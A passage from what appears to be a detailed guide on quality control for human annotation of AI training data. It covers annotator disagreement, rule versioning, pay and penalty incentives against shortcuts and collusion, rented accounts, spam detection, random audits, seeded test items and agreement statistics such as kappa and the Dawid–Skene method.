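| Source | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The writer knows the rule but overlooks the warning | Give feedback or retrain |
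| Ambiguous instructions | The guidelines don't say which warnings are unnecessary | Rewrite the rule |
| Missing information | The user doesn't name the blood pressure drug | Add the information or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | Two doctors disagree about how blunt an answer should be | Set a house style, or keep both judgements |
| Wrong person | A chatbot made a choice meant to show what people prefer | Remove the label |

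Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions for subjective disagreements too. That makes sense if the company wants a single style, but if it wants to learn what users prefer, a rule that forces agreement destroys that information.

Teams can ask a writer to judge the same item again some weeks later. A different answer suggests a slip or a guess, while the same answer suggests a settled reading or taste, and the writer's reasons should show which. Few teams do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 language-processing papers, of which only 56 reported such a test. They also suggest letting annotators say that an item cannot be labelled. They cite research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers.

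Disagreement among annotators often comes from the item itself. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers' labels were more mixed on texts that had divided other human annotators, although the comparison used only 20 texts. When reviewers overwrite minority labels, the reward model learns an exaggerated preference. Under the preference formula, if 70% of informed people prefer a gentle answer to a blunt one, the reward model should score the gentle answer 0.85 higher. If reviewers change minority labels until 95% favour the gentle answer, the gap grows to 2.94, and training pushes the model towards gentle answers more than three times as hard as people's preferences justify.

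The minority may also belong to a group that the majority does not represent. Munir and colleagues cite research in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. They treat disagreement mainly as a valuable signal, which is too generous for work where some people click without reading. The ibuprofen item also doesn't have two valid answers just because some writers dislike warnings. A reviewer should overwrite a label only if they can point to a fact or a written rule.

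### A procedure for rules, corrections and appeals

1. **Pilot the instructions.** Ask a few writers to find cases that the draft does not settle. Have the person responsible for the rule decide them, with expert advice on questions of fact, and describe each decision in words. Then have new writers label a small batch, and compare their labels with those of experts who have not seen the reviewers' comments.

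2. **Log disputes before anyone changes a label.** Record both answers, the reasons, the rule in question and who settled it. Many disputes about one rule suggest a problem with the rule, while many disputes about one writer across different rules suggest that the writer needs help. Include cases settled in consensus meetings.

3. **Version the rules.** Number and date each change, and store the version with every label. The Buenos Aires firm kept records of clients' changes as a kind of insurance, to prove that it had followed instructions. They also prevent contradictory training data. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater, told the Guardian that since February 2025 Gemini has been allowed to repeat a racial slur that the user typed, which had previously been forbidden. Google said its hate speech policies had not changed. If half the labels on such answers followed each rule, the reward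 model would learn no preference either way.

4. **Re-check items labelled under old rules.** Find the items that the change could affect and have people relabel a random 50 without seeing the old labels. If many change, relabel the rest. If none do, probably no more than about 6% of the others would. Update the answers to seeded items at the same time, or the test will punish writers who follow the new rule.

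5. **Let writers appeal.** Send appeals to someone who did not make the correction, and let the person responsible for the rule see a sample directly. Don't reduce a writer's pay or score while an appeal is open, and send any change in the rule to everyone who uses it. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) points out that workers are well placed to notice problems in data but have historically not been asked. If writers had appealed against just one in twenty of the 300 bad corrections in the first batch, the author of the warnings rule would have received 15 complaints about the same phrase.

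## Paying and scoring people so that gaming the checks does not pay

A writer who understands the rules may still earn more by ignoring them. Suppose a vendor pays $30 for an example answer that takes 60 minutes to write honestly, or 10 minutes with a shortcut such as rewording an old answer. Reviewers read 30% of the answers and recognise half of the shortcuts they read. The vendor therefore catches 15% of the shortcuts and doesn't pay for them. Honest work earns 50 cents a minute, while the shortcut earns an average of $25.50 for 10 minutes, or $2.55 a minute.

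A writer who takes the shortcut every time completes 6.7 tasks on average by the time the vendor catches one. The writer has then earned $170 in 67 minutes, when honest work would have earned $33. The shortcut stops paying only if getting caught also costs the difference, about $137, in lost future work. In general, the loss must be at least:

W(1 − q − t/T)/q

W is the pay per task, q is the chance that the vendor catches a shortcut, and t/T is the time the shortcut takes divided by the time honest work takes. The table changes one input at a time.

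| Change to the example | Loss needed to deter the shortcut |
|---|---|
| None | $137 |
| Review 10% of answers | $470 |
| Review every answer | $20 |
| Recognise 80% of the shortcuts reviewed | $74 |
| The shortcut takes 30 minutes | $70 |
| Honest work takes 90 minutes | $148 |
| The task pays $60 | $273 |

In the last row, higher pay increases the reward for cheating, but it also makes the job more worth keeping. If the writer could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, each future hour at $30 is worth an extra $10, so the prospect of 14 more hours is enough to deter the shortcut. At $40 an hour, nine hours are enough. At $22, it takes 50 hours, and at $20 no number of hours is enough, because the writer could earn the same elsewhere.

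The example also assumes that writers can always fill the time they save with another task. If the vendor instead gives each writer a fixed number of tasks, and the writer uses the saved time to earn $20 an hour elsewhere, the loss needed falls to $81. A shared queue raises it, because the fastest writers get the most tasks.

### What reviewers gain by approving everything

Approving an item takes seconds and is usually the right verdict. If 5% of items are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 60% of the errors but gets 2% of the correct items wrong is right 96.1% of the time. An auditor would have to check thousands of verdicts from each to tell the two apart reliably. If only 2% of items are wrong, the reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time and the careful reviewer 97.2%, so ranking them by accuracy wrongly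 puts the careful reviewer second.

Paying reviewers by the item adds to the temptation to rush. At $5 an item, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each earns $20 an hour, and one who approves an item every minute earns $300.

Paying for corrections encourages needless edits. A bonus for every changed line pays as much for swapping two synonyms as for correcting a dose, and the swap takes less time. For the same reason, Argonaut's count of errors caught would have been a bad basis for bonuses.

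Reviewers gain from being lenient towards friends when their standing depends on the people they review. If writers rate their reviewers, or a team leader's bonus depends on how many items the team delivers, sending back a friend's work hurts both the reviewer and the friend.

Reviewers can also protect themselves by being harsh. Suppose the vendor deducts $10 for every error that a reviewer misses, but only $1 for every correct item that the reviewer returns. The reviewer then loses the least money by returning every item with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being wrong. If the returned items each have a 10% chance of being wrong, about nine out of ten returns will be mistakes. The two deductions should reflect what each mistake costs the vendor, including the writer's wasted time.

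### Paying reviewers to find planted faults

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract for someone whose effort nobody else can see. A 2010 draft explains the idea with an example in which Ann owns a restaurant and Bob checks each night whether the till matches the bills. If Ann pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

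In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

The rarer the planted faults, the more a vendor must pay reviewers for catching each one. Suppose a vendor plants faults in 5% of items, knows the rest are sound, and estimates that checking an item takes $2 worth of a reviewer's effort. It could pay $2.11 ($2/0.95) for passing a sound item and $40 ($2/0.05) for catching a fault. A reviewer who always approves or always rejects would then earn an average of $2 per item. One who checks every item and makes no mistakes would earn $4, or $2 after subtracting the effort, so checking becomes the best choice if the vendor raises both payments above these amounts.

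Real reviewers make mistakes, so the vendor must divide both rewards by d − f, the catch rate minus the introduced-error rate. With rates of 60% and 2%, the rewards rise to $3.63 and $69. If the vendor knows the right answer to only one item in twenty, the rewards must be twenty times larger still, $73 and $1,379, because the reviewer must be willing to check all twenty items when only one can earn a reward. Making half of the test items faulty would bring both rewards to about $138.

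Rahman acknowledges that the contract can require unrealistically large payments, but notes that these payments can also represent the value of a continuing relationship. A vendor could therefore make a reviewer's future work depend on the test results instead of paying large bonuses. This incentive fails if the reviewer expects the project to end soon.

The contract also requires secrecy and a known answer. If the worker tells the monitor what the owner has planted, neither has to make an effort. According to Cox, contractors on OpenAI projects already post examples in Slack channels to ask whether the text came from AI. Test items could leak the same way. On matters of taste, the vendor may have no right answer to test against.

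### When writers and reviewers protect each other

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), an early version of a 1986 article, Jean Tirole analysed what happens when a supervisor and a worker can do each other favours. In his example, a worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample for faults. An engineer on a fixed wage, with nothing to gain from the worker, has no reason to lie to the owner. But if the owner can't see favours between the two, the worker and engineer do best by hiding the faults and sharing the benefit. The engineer's reports are then worthless, and the owner is better off without the engineer.

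In the writer's example, a writer caught taking a shortcut loses $30 in pay and $137 in future work. If the vendor pays a reviewer $20 for each confirmed report, the writer and reviewer both gain when the reviewer keeps quiet in return for a favour worth between $20 and $167. A heavier penalty deters shortcuts as long as reviewers are honest, but it also raises how much a writer would pay for silence.

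The favours are rarely cash. Tirole cites studies of French public bodies in which foremen sided with their workers and got a calmer workshop in return. Long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, so Tirole supports moving supervisors around, using outside auditors and reviewing work anonymously. Supervisors can also be given a fixed pot of rewards to share out, which stops them from rating everyone highly, though favouritism remains possible. Tirole describes some of this evidence as casual, but annotation vendors can try the main remedies cheaply because their software can send each item to a random reviewer and hide the names.

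A writer might also pay a reviewer in advance not to check the work. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. The reviewer then rubber-stamps the work and has no finding to falsify.

Threats can silence a reviewer too. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies a worker who can retaliate against likely informants. If the company responds too directly to reports, its actions reveal who made them, so the paper recommends making those actions depend less closely on reports. For example, a vendor with reports about five writers could retest those five and another 15 chosen at random. A retested writer would then know only that there was a one-in-four chance that someone had reported them.

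According to *Brexit Means Brexit*, many clients on Mechanical Turk also fear retaliation on sites where workers review them, so they avoid rejecting work. Dishonest workers can therefore keep high approval ratings, so the usual entry requirement of 98% approval over at least 1,000 tasks doesn't exclude them.

Tirole's and Rahman's models assume that the employer honours the contract and knows whom it is paying. But vendors can cut rates or end projects without notice, and they can't always tell who is using an account.

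### Rented and sold accounts

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier's rates depend on the worker's country, so people in low-wage countries can earn more through a European or American account. A broker registers the account with a local resident's identity documents and phone number. The worker then connects through a residential proxy, which makes the traffic appear to come from a home in that country.

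A reporter posing as a buyer paid $70 for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour, plus another $30 for a software add-on. The seller then demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. The reporters also advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings. One applicant in Kenya said a Canadian owner already paid 50%. Another, who asked for more work, said Outlier had blocked 40 accounts used by a team.

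These claims come from people in an illicit trade, and they don't show how much training data it produces. But if a buyer really can replace a blocked account for $70, the trade weakens the penalty, because a ban then costs only about half of the $137 needed in the example. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behaviour for fraud and deactivates suspicious accounts as necessary. A worker in Germany said Outlier had begun banning many more people.

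When someone works from a rented account, the vendor no longer knows whose expertise or preferences it is buying, and one person's good record can qualify someone else for harder tasks. The work can still be good. The applicant with the Canadian account thought that bad work got accounts suspended, which gives both the owner and the user a reason to avoid it.

Multiple accounts also undermine random review, because one person may end up approving their own work. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes software that groups accounts by how similarly they behave, using test questions to help find those one person controls. Workers who collude also behave alike, so the software can flag them too. It could also flag honest writers who share a misreading, so an investigator should look for other evidence before closing any accounts.

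### What gaming looks like in the data

Many people who game the checks pass simple tests. *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 1,000 workers on the CrowdFlower platform that included two easy attention checks. At least one check was failed by 432 workers. Of the 568 who passed both, only 335 answered everything acceptably.

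Five experts classified the other 665 workers. More than 70% were either "fast deceivers", who typed gibberish or pasted the same text everywhere, or "rule breakers", who ignored instructions such as how many keywords to supply. About 13% were "smart deceivers", who followed the format but gave meaningless answers, such as "one, two, three" when asked for keywords. About one in twelve of the people who passed both checks were smart deceivers. The experts also found people who answered properly but made a mistake on a check, and an automatic filter would have rejected them.

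*How Much Spam Can You Take?*, by Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff, studied a task closer to rating chatbot answers. Thirty-three Mechanical Turk workers used a five-point scale to rate how relevant documents were to a search. The team counted a rating as correct if it matched the majority.

| Type of worker | Share of workers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 55% | 75% |
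| Honest but imprecise | 6% | 45% |
| Answers at random | 21% | 20% |
| Mostly random, with some proper answers | 9% | 52% |
| Repeats the same few answers | 9% | 35% |

The people who mixed random and proper answers scored higher than the honest but imprecise ones, so an accuracy threshold could remove honest workers before cheats. The exact gap means little because each group had only two or three people. Vuurens and colleagues suggest that cheats may answer properly when a question looks easy enough to be a test.

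Speed alone is no better a test. In Pew Research Center's study of online surveys, 76% of bogus respondents passed both an attention check and a speed check. Pew also cites research in which people who connected through server farms took twice as long as others, possibly because they struggled with English or were doing several tasks at once.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that most spammers' labels are statistically indistinguishable from real annotators' labels, and that the detectable minority tend to give the same answer every time. A filter that flags unusual answers treats variation as spam, so it may remove honest people who disagree and keep the spammers who repeat one answer.

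Deliberate sabotage has a different motive. The contractor who told Cox about choosing the worst answers said in September 2026 that the aim was to sabotage the models' training. Finding the worst answer takes as much reading as finding the best, so it saves no time. Pay rules can't remove the profit from sabotage that earns nothing extra, but the vendor can still detect it and remove the person.

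The contractor wasn't sure how much difference the sabotage made, because hundreds of other people were also rating prompts. If 5% of writers always chose the answer they thought was worse, an 80% preference for the better answer would appear in the labels as 77%. It would take twice as many random clickers to have the same effect, since they pick the answer they prefer half the time. One saboteur among hundreds probably does little harm, but a saboteur who is one of only three specialists labeling all the questions about a rare disease could do a lot. One anonymous account is not enough to estimate how common this is.

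### Time limits, quotas and hourly pay

Vendors use time limits to stop people from padding their hours, but a limit that is too short removes the reason to be honest. When doing the $30 task honestly takes 90 minutes instead of 60, the loss needed to deter the shortcut rises only from $137 to $148. But honest work then earns $20 an hour, which the writer could get elsewhere, so losing the job would cost the writer nothing.

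For The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* (also published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, bylined 科技迷M, 2026), Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 contractors. Nearly all said that requirements grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. When one retail specialist's time limit per task had fallen from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, the specialist switched off the tracking software and turned to chatbots for help. On another project, people dropped whatever they were doing to grab tasks before a shared queue emptied.

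A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris worked unpaid for fear of losing the job, reading instructions with the timer off and finishing tasks that ran over the time limit. The work may have been careful, but this made the time records false. If a task takes 60 minutes and writers log only 45, a vendor that relies on its records will think a 45-minute limit is fair.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. On some projects, people who ran over time received a lower rate, and after a further limit they received nothing. One teacher spent two hours reworking a document and fixed one of the two problems the system had flagged, but ran out of time before finding the other. In the $30 example, if the vendor caught 15% of the flaws, submitting a flawed answer just before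 such a deadline would earn $25.50 on average, while submitting a correct answer a minute late would earn nothing.

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but creates one for idling, since a writer can take a ten-minute shortcut and log an hour. Vendors respond with monitoring. Insightful, the software that Mercor uses, prompts contractors to say whether they are working if they haven't typed for a few minutes, and time it classifies as unproductive may come off their pay. This can penalize careful checking, such as reading about the drug lisinopril. An hourly rate with a strict time limit on each task is also, in effect, pay by the item. Argonaut's hourly pay for reviewers avoided some of these problems by giving them time to write comments.

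Unpaid hours also lower the hourly pay for honest work. A British contractor told AlgorithmWatch that they did 36 hours of paid work at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training, which averages $11.25 an hour. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

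These accounts show why contractors cut corners or hide their hours, but they come from people who chose to talk, and none compares the accuracy of labels under different pay rules. A vendor could test this by randomly assigning similar writers to different pay rules and having experts judge the labels without knowing which rules each writer worked under.

### Punishment, better pay and stable work

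Removing dishonest people stops them from spoiling more data, but it doesn't always deter others. One contractor told Cox that people lose their jobs for using AI "all the time", yet colleagues evidently keep trying it. Delaying payment gives people more to lose. In the $30 example, holding back pay for the last five tasks puts $150 at stake, more than the $137 needed. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* notes that delayed payment can discourage fraud but doesn't prevent it.

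Both penalties also fall on honest people. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended their account for an unspecified breach of policy while it owed them $20–30, and that it never paid them or gave a proper explanation. Suppose reviewers read 30% of answers and wrongly accuse the writers of 2% of the honest answers they read. If the vendor removes people at the first accusation, about one honest writer in nine will be removed within 20 tasks.

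Forgiving the first offence would spare most wrongly accused writers, but a dishonest writer could then take shortcuts until the first warning, behave afterwards, and keep an average gain of $137. It is better to have a second person examine the evidence before anyone loses work or pay. The vendor can also reduce unreliable workers' pay instead of removing them, although this also punishes honest mistakes and gives workers less reason to keep the job.

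The evidence for higher pay is mixed. Gadiraju and colleagues cite an earlier finding that higher pay attracted more workers but did not improve their work. In their own survey, people had unlimited time and rated the pay 3.8 out of 5, yet many still cheated. But the survey was a single task paying 20 cents, and workers had no future job to protect. Sorokin and Forsyth varied the pay for labelling images in 2008. They got sloppy work at very low rates and better work as pay rose, but still higher rates made the work worse, apparently by attracting cheats. Higher pay therefore needs to come with checks on who is doing the work.

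The case for stable work rests more on the arithmetic than on experiments. Vendors often offer unstable work. Futurism reports that Mercor suddenly dropped thousands of data labellers, then hired them back for a similar project at considerably lower pay. Workers who expect this have little reason to protect a good record.

A vendor could instead guarantee 20 more hours to writers whose work passes review. If the work pays $30 an hour and writers could earn $20 elsewhere, a writer who fails review loses $200. The guarantee costs the vendor nothing extra as long as there is work to give out. Reviewing 60% of answers instead of 30% would also deter the shortcut, because a failed review would then need to cost the writer only $53. But if each review costs $15, the extra reviews would add an average of $4.50 per answer.

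The guarantee stops working near the end, when fewer than 14 hours of work remain and less than $137 is at stake. The vendor can then review every answer, which reduces the loss needed to deter gaming to $20, or two hours of future work. For the last two hours, it can hold back $20 of pay until the reviews are finished.

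## Testing reviewers and auditing finished work

A reviewer who returns nothing for a week may have received perfect work or may have read none of it, and the vendor's records look the same either way. To tell the difference, the vendor has to measure what each tier catches, misses and spoils. It can do so by repeating the same steps for every batch:

1. Draw a random sample of finished items.
2. Have auditors judge the sample blind, without seeing who did the work or what earlier tiers decided.
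3. Mix seeded items into the normal queues. Writers get questions with known answers, and reviewers get both planted errors and sound work.
4. Estimate each tier's rates by comparing the writer's version, the reviewer's version and the right answer, and allow for the auditors' own mistakes.
5. Use the results to accept or reject the batch, retrain people, rewrite rules or move reviews to where they catch more.
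6. Start again with the next batch, since people, tasks and rules change.

### Why the sample has to be random

An audit of suspicious items shows how accurate the vendor's suspicions are, but little about the rest of the batch. In the earlier batch of 200 medical and 800 everyday questions, auditing only the medical questions would give an error rate of 50%, although the rate is only 20% overall. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, warn that the same problem arises when software for finding likely errors picks the audit sample. Argonaut kept a random portion of its reviews for a similar reason.

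The vendor can still audit risky items more heavily if it knows each item's chance of selection. Suppose it audits 100 medical and 100 everyday questions and finds error rates of 50% and 12.5%. Weighting each rate by its group's share of the batch gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 12.5%, or 20%. This works only if every item has some chance of selection.

Auditors need to work blind for the same reasons reviewers do. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that the people who checked its AI model's verdicts did not work blind.

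### How many items to audit

If auditors check 100 random items and find no errors, the batch may still have an error rate of about 3%. At that rate, the chance of a sample with no errors is 0.97 to the power of 100, or 4.8%, so a vendor that wants 95% confidence can only just rule out a 3% error rate. Ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 300 random items with no errors.

Even when auditors find errors, a sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. For a batch of 1,000 items with a true error rate of 5%, Klie and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 4 percentage points from a sample of 100 and 2.75 points from a sample of 200. They recommend exact confidence intervals because the usual approximation is inaccurate when error rates are near zero.

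The precision of an audit depends mainly on how many items are sampled, so a fixed rule such as "audit a tenth" can mislead. A tenth of a 200-item batch is 20 items. If 5% of the batch is wrong, those 20 will contain no errors about a third of the time.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but a writer who misreads a rule makes the same mistake repeatedly. If a sample of *n* items contains *m* from each writer, and errors by the same writer have a correlation of ρ, the sample carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent items. With ten items from each of ten writers and a correlation of 0.1, the 100 items are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. Adding items from new writers therefore helps more than adding items from the same writers.

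A vendor that only needs to accept or reject a batch can often check fewer items by using *acceptance sampling*, a method long used in manufacturing. The vendor chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one and how often it will tolerate a wrong verdict on each. In the sequential version, auditors check one item at a time and stop once the evidence clearly supports accepting or rejecting the batch. Klie and colleagues simulated this on two public datasets with known errors, using a strict plan that treats a 1% error rate as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. In a dataset of news sentences with a 6.4% error rate, sequential checking stopped after 92 items on average, while a plan with a fixed sample needed 585. In a set of film reviews with a 2% error rate, between the two limits, sequential checking took 462 items on average and could end in either acceptance or rejection.

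Dai and colleagues accepted a batch if the researchers agreed with 90% of the labels in a sample, but the reliability of this rule depends heavily on the sample size. With a sample of 100, a batch with 15% of its labels wrong would pass about one time in ten, even if the researchers' judgements were perfect.

### Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

Suppose auditors mark 3% of a batch as wrong, but they catch only half of all errors and wrongly flag 1% of good items. Let *a* be the share they flag, π the true error rate, *d* their catch rate and *f* the share of good items they flag. The flagged items are the errors they catch plus the good items they misjudge:

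a = πd + (1 − π)f = f + π(d − f)

Subtracting *f* and dividing by *d* − *f* gives:

π = (a − f) / (d − f) = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01) = 4.1%

In a batch of 1,000, about 41 items are wrong. The auditors flag 30 items, of which 20 are wrong and 10 are good. The missed errors and false flags partly cancel, so the total makes the auditing look more accurate than it was. The correction estimates how many items are wrong but can't identify them.

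Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that grade answers and gives a formula for the margin of error, which works equally well for human auditors. If the vendor audited 1,000 items and had tested the auditors on 50 planted errors and 500 sound items, the 4.1% would have a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. A third of the uncertainty comes from *f* and only 15% from *d*, so testing the auditors on more sound items would narrow the margin more than planting more errors.

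Correcting a count for classification errors matters most when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which criticisms in different scientists' reviews of the same paper made the same point. The model correctly identified an estimated 87.1% of matching pairs and 96.8% of non-matching ones. At those rates, if the model labels 5% of pairs as matches, only 2.1% actually match, because most of the apparent matches are false alarms.

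The correction can also fail completely: if the auditors in the example wrongly flag 3% of good items instead of 1%, the estimated error rate drops to zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tried the correction on film recommendations with only three labelled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error grows sharply as *d* − *f* approaches zero, which happens when a checker is barely better than chance.

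A clean audit is also less reassuring when the auditors are poor at catching errors. If they catch half of all errors and flag nothing in a sample of 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. If they catch a fifth, it could be as high as about 15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined an automatic checker that caught about a fifth of errors, concludes that a flag rate near zero is almost useless for estimating the true error rate.

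Accept-or-reject decisions need the same allowance. The original auditors would flag 1.5% of a batch with 1% wrong and 2.5% of a batch with 3% wrong. This halves the gap between good and bad batches, so telling them apart takes a larger sample.

### Planting errors for reviewers

A random audit measures reviewers well only when writers make many mistakes. If 20% of writers' work is wrong, an audit of 200 items will include about 40 that writers got wrong, and the vendor can count how many the reviewers fixed. If only 3% is wrong, the audit will include about six, too few to estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch. Seeded items solve this by adding deliberate errors for reviewers to find.

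Measuring reviewers' catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 14 points. The true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Halving the margin takes 200 planted errors.

Reviewers also need to be tested on seeded items that are sound, because someone who rejects everything catches every planted error. If reviewers spoil 2 of 100 sound items, the introduced-error rate could be between 0.2% and 7%. With a catch rate of 60%, the lowest error rate that repeated review can reach would then be between 0.4% and 10%. If they spoiled 10 of 500 instead, the range for the introduced-error rate would narrow to roughly 1–3.7%.

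Byrne, Castañón and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Activities of People Worldwide*, tested reviewers with both kinds of known item. Their project collected 1.45 million video clips of everyday actions and promoted reviewers from among the people who filmed them. Usually three reviewers scored each video, for a fixed fee per review, and the person who submitted it got paid only if its average score reached a minimum. The project mixed in some videos that it had deliberately corrupted and others that an administrator had already judged, and gave reviewers feedback on how they did.

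A corrupted video is certainly faulty, but it may be easier to spot than a real mistake. In the earlier example of easy and hard errors, a vendor that plants only easy ones will measure a catch rate of 95% when the real one is 60%. If it plants mistakes that earlier reviewers missed, it will measure 29%, which is too low. The best source of test errors is a blind audit of writers' work before anyone reviews it, because this supplies easy and hard errors in roughly the proportions reviewers face. It still leaves out any error the auditors can't recognise.

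The vendor must also remove the planted errors afterwards. Otherwise, the ones that reviewers miss will go into the training set.

### Letting writers see their test results

Seeded items can be used to teach writers as well as to measure their work. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to draw boxes around the faces in photographs. The score measured how closely their boxes matched the correct ones, with zero for a missed face. The photographs contained up to 14 faces, and workers did worse on those with more faces.

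Workers without tests scored an average of 73.7 out of 100. Workers who were tested on about one in every five photographs, and saw the right answer beside their own after submitting each test, averaged 75.5. This method is known as *visible gold*. Other remedies, such as paying by the number of faces or splitting up the work, did no better than the baseline, and most did worse.

The timing of the tests mattered over longer periods of work. When all the tests came at the start, average quality was the same, but it declined as people worked. Testing often at first and then tapering to one in twenty kept quality steady with about 11 tests per 100 photographs instead of 20. Bonuses and warnings worked about equally well.

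The best version scored 79.3. In that version, anyone who failed a test immediately got another, and people who failed three in a row with a low average lost access to the task. Workers also saw their running scores and could earn bonuses. Hettiachchi and colleagues introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Some of the gain may have come from weaker workers leaving.

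A test that shows writers its answers can teach them mistakes if the answer key is wrong. If the key treats a needed drug warning as padding, the feedback will spread that misreading faster than a reviewer could. But writers who see the answers can also notice the mistake and report it, which they can't do when the answers are hidden.

### How test items leak

Workers can easily tell one another about visible tests, and hidden ones can leak too. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser add-on and a shared server that let workers pool what they had seen and work out which items were probably tests. The method works because a vendor has a limited number of known answers and has to reuse them. It still worked against various attempts to randomise the tests or generate them automatically.

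Workers can identify hidden tests by comparing notes. Suppose a vendor has 200 hidden tests and gives 20 to each writer, while every ordinary item goes to only one writer. Any item that two writers recognise must then be a test. If 30 writers compare notes, there is an 82% chance that at least two of them have seen any given test.

In Checco and colleagues' experiment, workers spent longer on the items marked as likely tests but did not neglect the others, so overall quality rose. Contractors who rush through ordinary items to earn more might behave differently. If reviewers catch 60% of real errors, but recognise half of the planted ones and catch all of those, the vendor will measure a catch rate of 80%.

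Retiring tests after a few uses slows the leak, and giving some ordinary items to several people makes a repeated item less obviously a test. An audit sample can't leak because it is drawn after the work is finished, but it costs more because an expert has to judge each item afresh. If people do much better on planted items than on audited ones of similar difficulty, they have probably learned to recognise the tests.

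### What agreement can and cannot show

Many projects have no answer key and instead report how often people agree. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that agreement rates count shared mistakes as successes. In the earlier example of two writers who are each right 80% of the time, shared mistakes make up 4% of all items.

Statistics such as Cohen's kappa subtract the agreement that chance would produce. If *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected from how often each person uses each label, kappa is (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

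Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. Suppose two raters mark answers as safe or unsafe, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. They agree on 82% of items. If half the answers are unsafe, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are unsafe, each rater says "safe" 86% of the time, chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25. A vendor that requires a kappa of 0.6 would pass these raters when half the answers are unsafe and fail them when only 5% are.

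Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that raters are careless. Nor does high agreement prove that they are right, as the misread warnings rule showed.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

The pattern of agreement among three or more people reveals more than the average does. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each choose the better of two answers for the same items. Ana and Ben agree on 74%, Ana and Cara on 66%, and Ben and Cara on 62%. For each person, let *s* be twice their accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If their errors are independent and equally likely whichever answer is better, then for any two people, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their *s* values:

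- Ana × Ben = 0.48
- Ana × Cara = 0.32
- Ben × Cara = 0.24

Multiplying the two products that include Ana and dividing by the third gives the square of her *s*, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Her *s* is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses this *triplet method* to combine noisy sources of labels. The method has to assume that people are right more often than wrong, because three people who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other as often as these three do.

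Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for medical records, where several doctors might record different things about one patient. It allows for any number of people and labels, and for people who make one kind of mistake more than another. It starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each person's error rates as if those answers were right, uses the rates to calculate a probability for each possible answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

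Passonneau and Carpenter give a small case that shows how the method can overrule a majority. In terms of safety ratings, suppose 20% of answers are unsafe and the estimated rates are:

| Rater | Calls unsafe answers unsafe | Calls safe answers unsafe | Verdict on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Safe |

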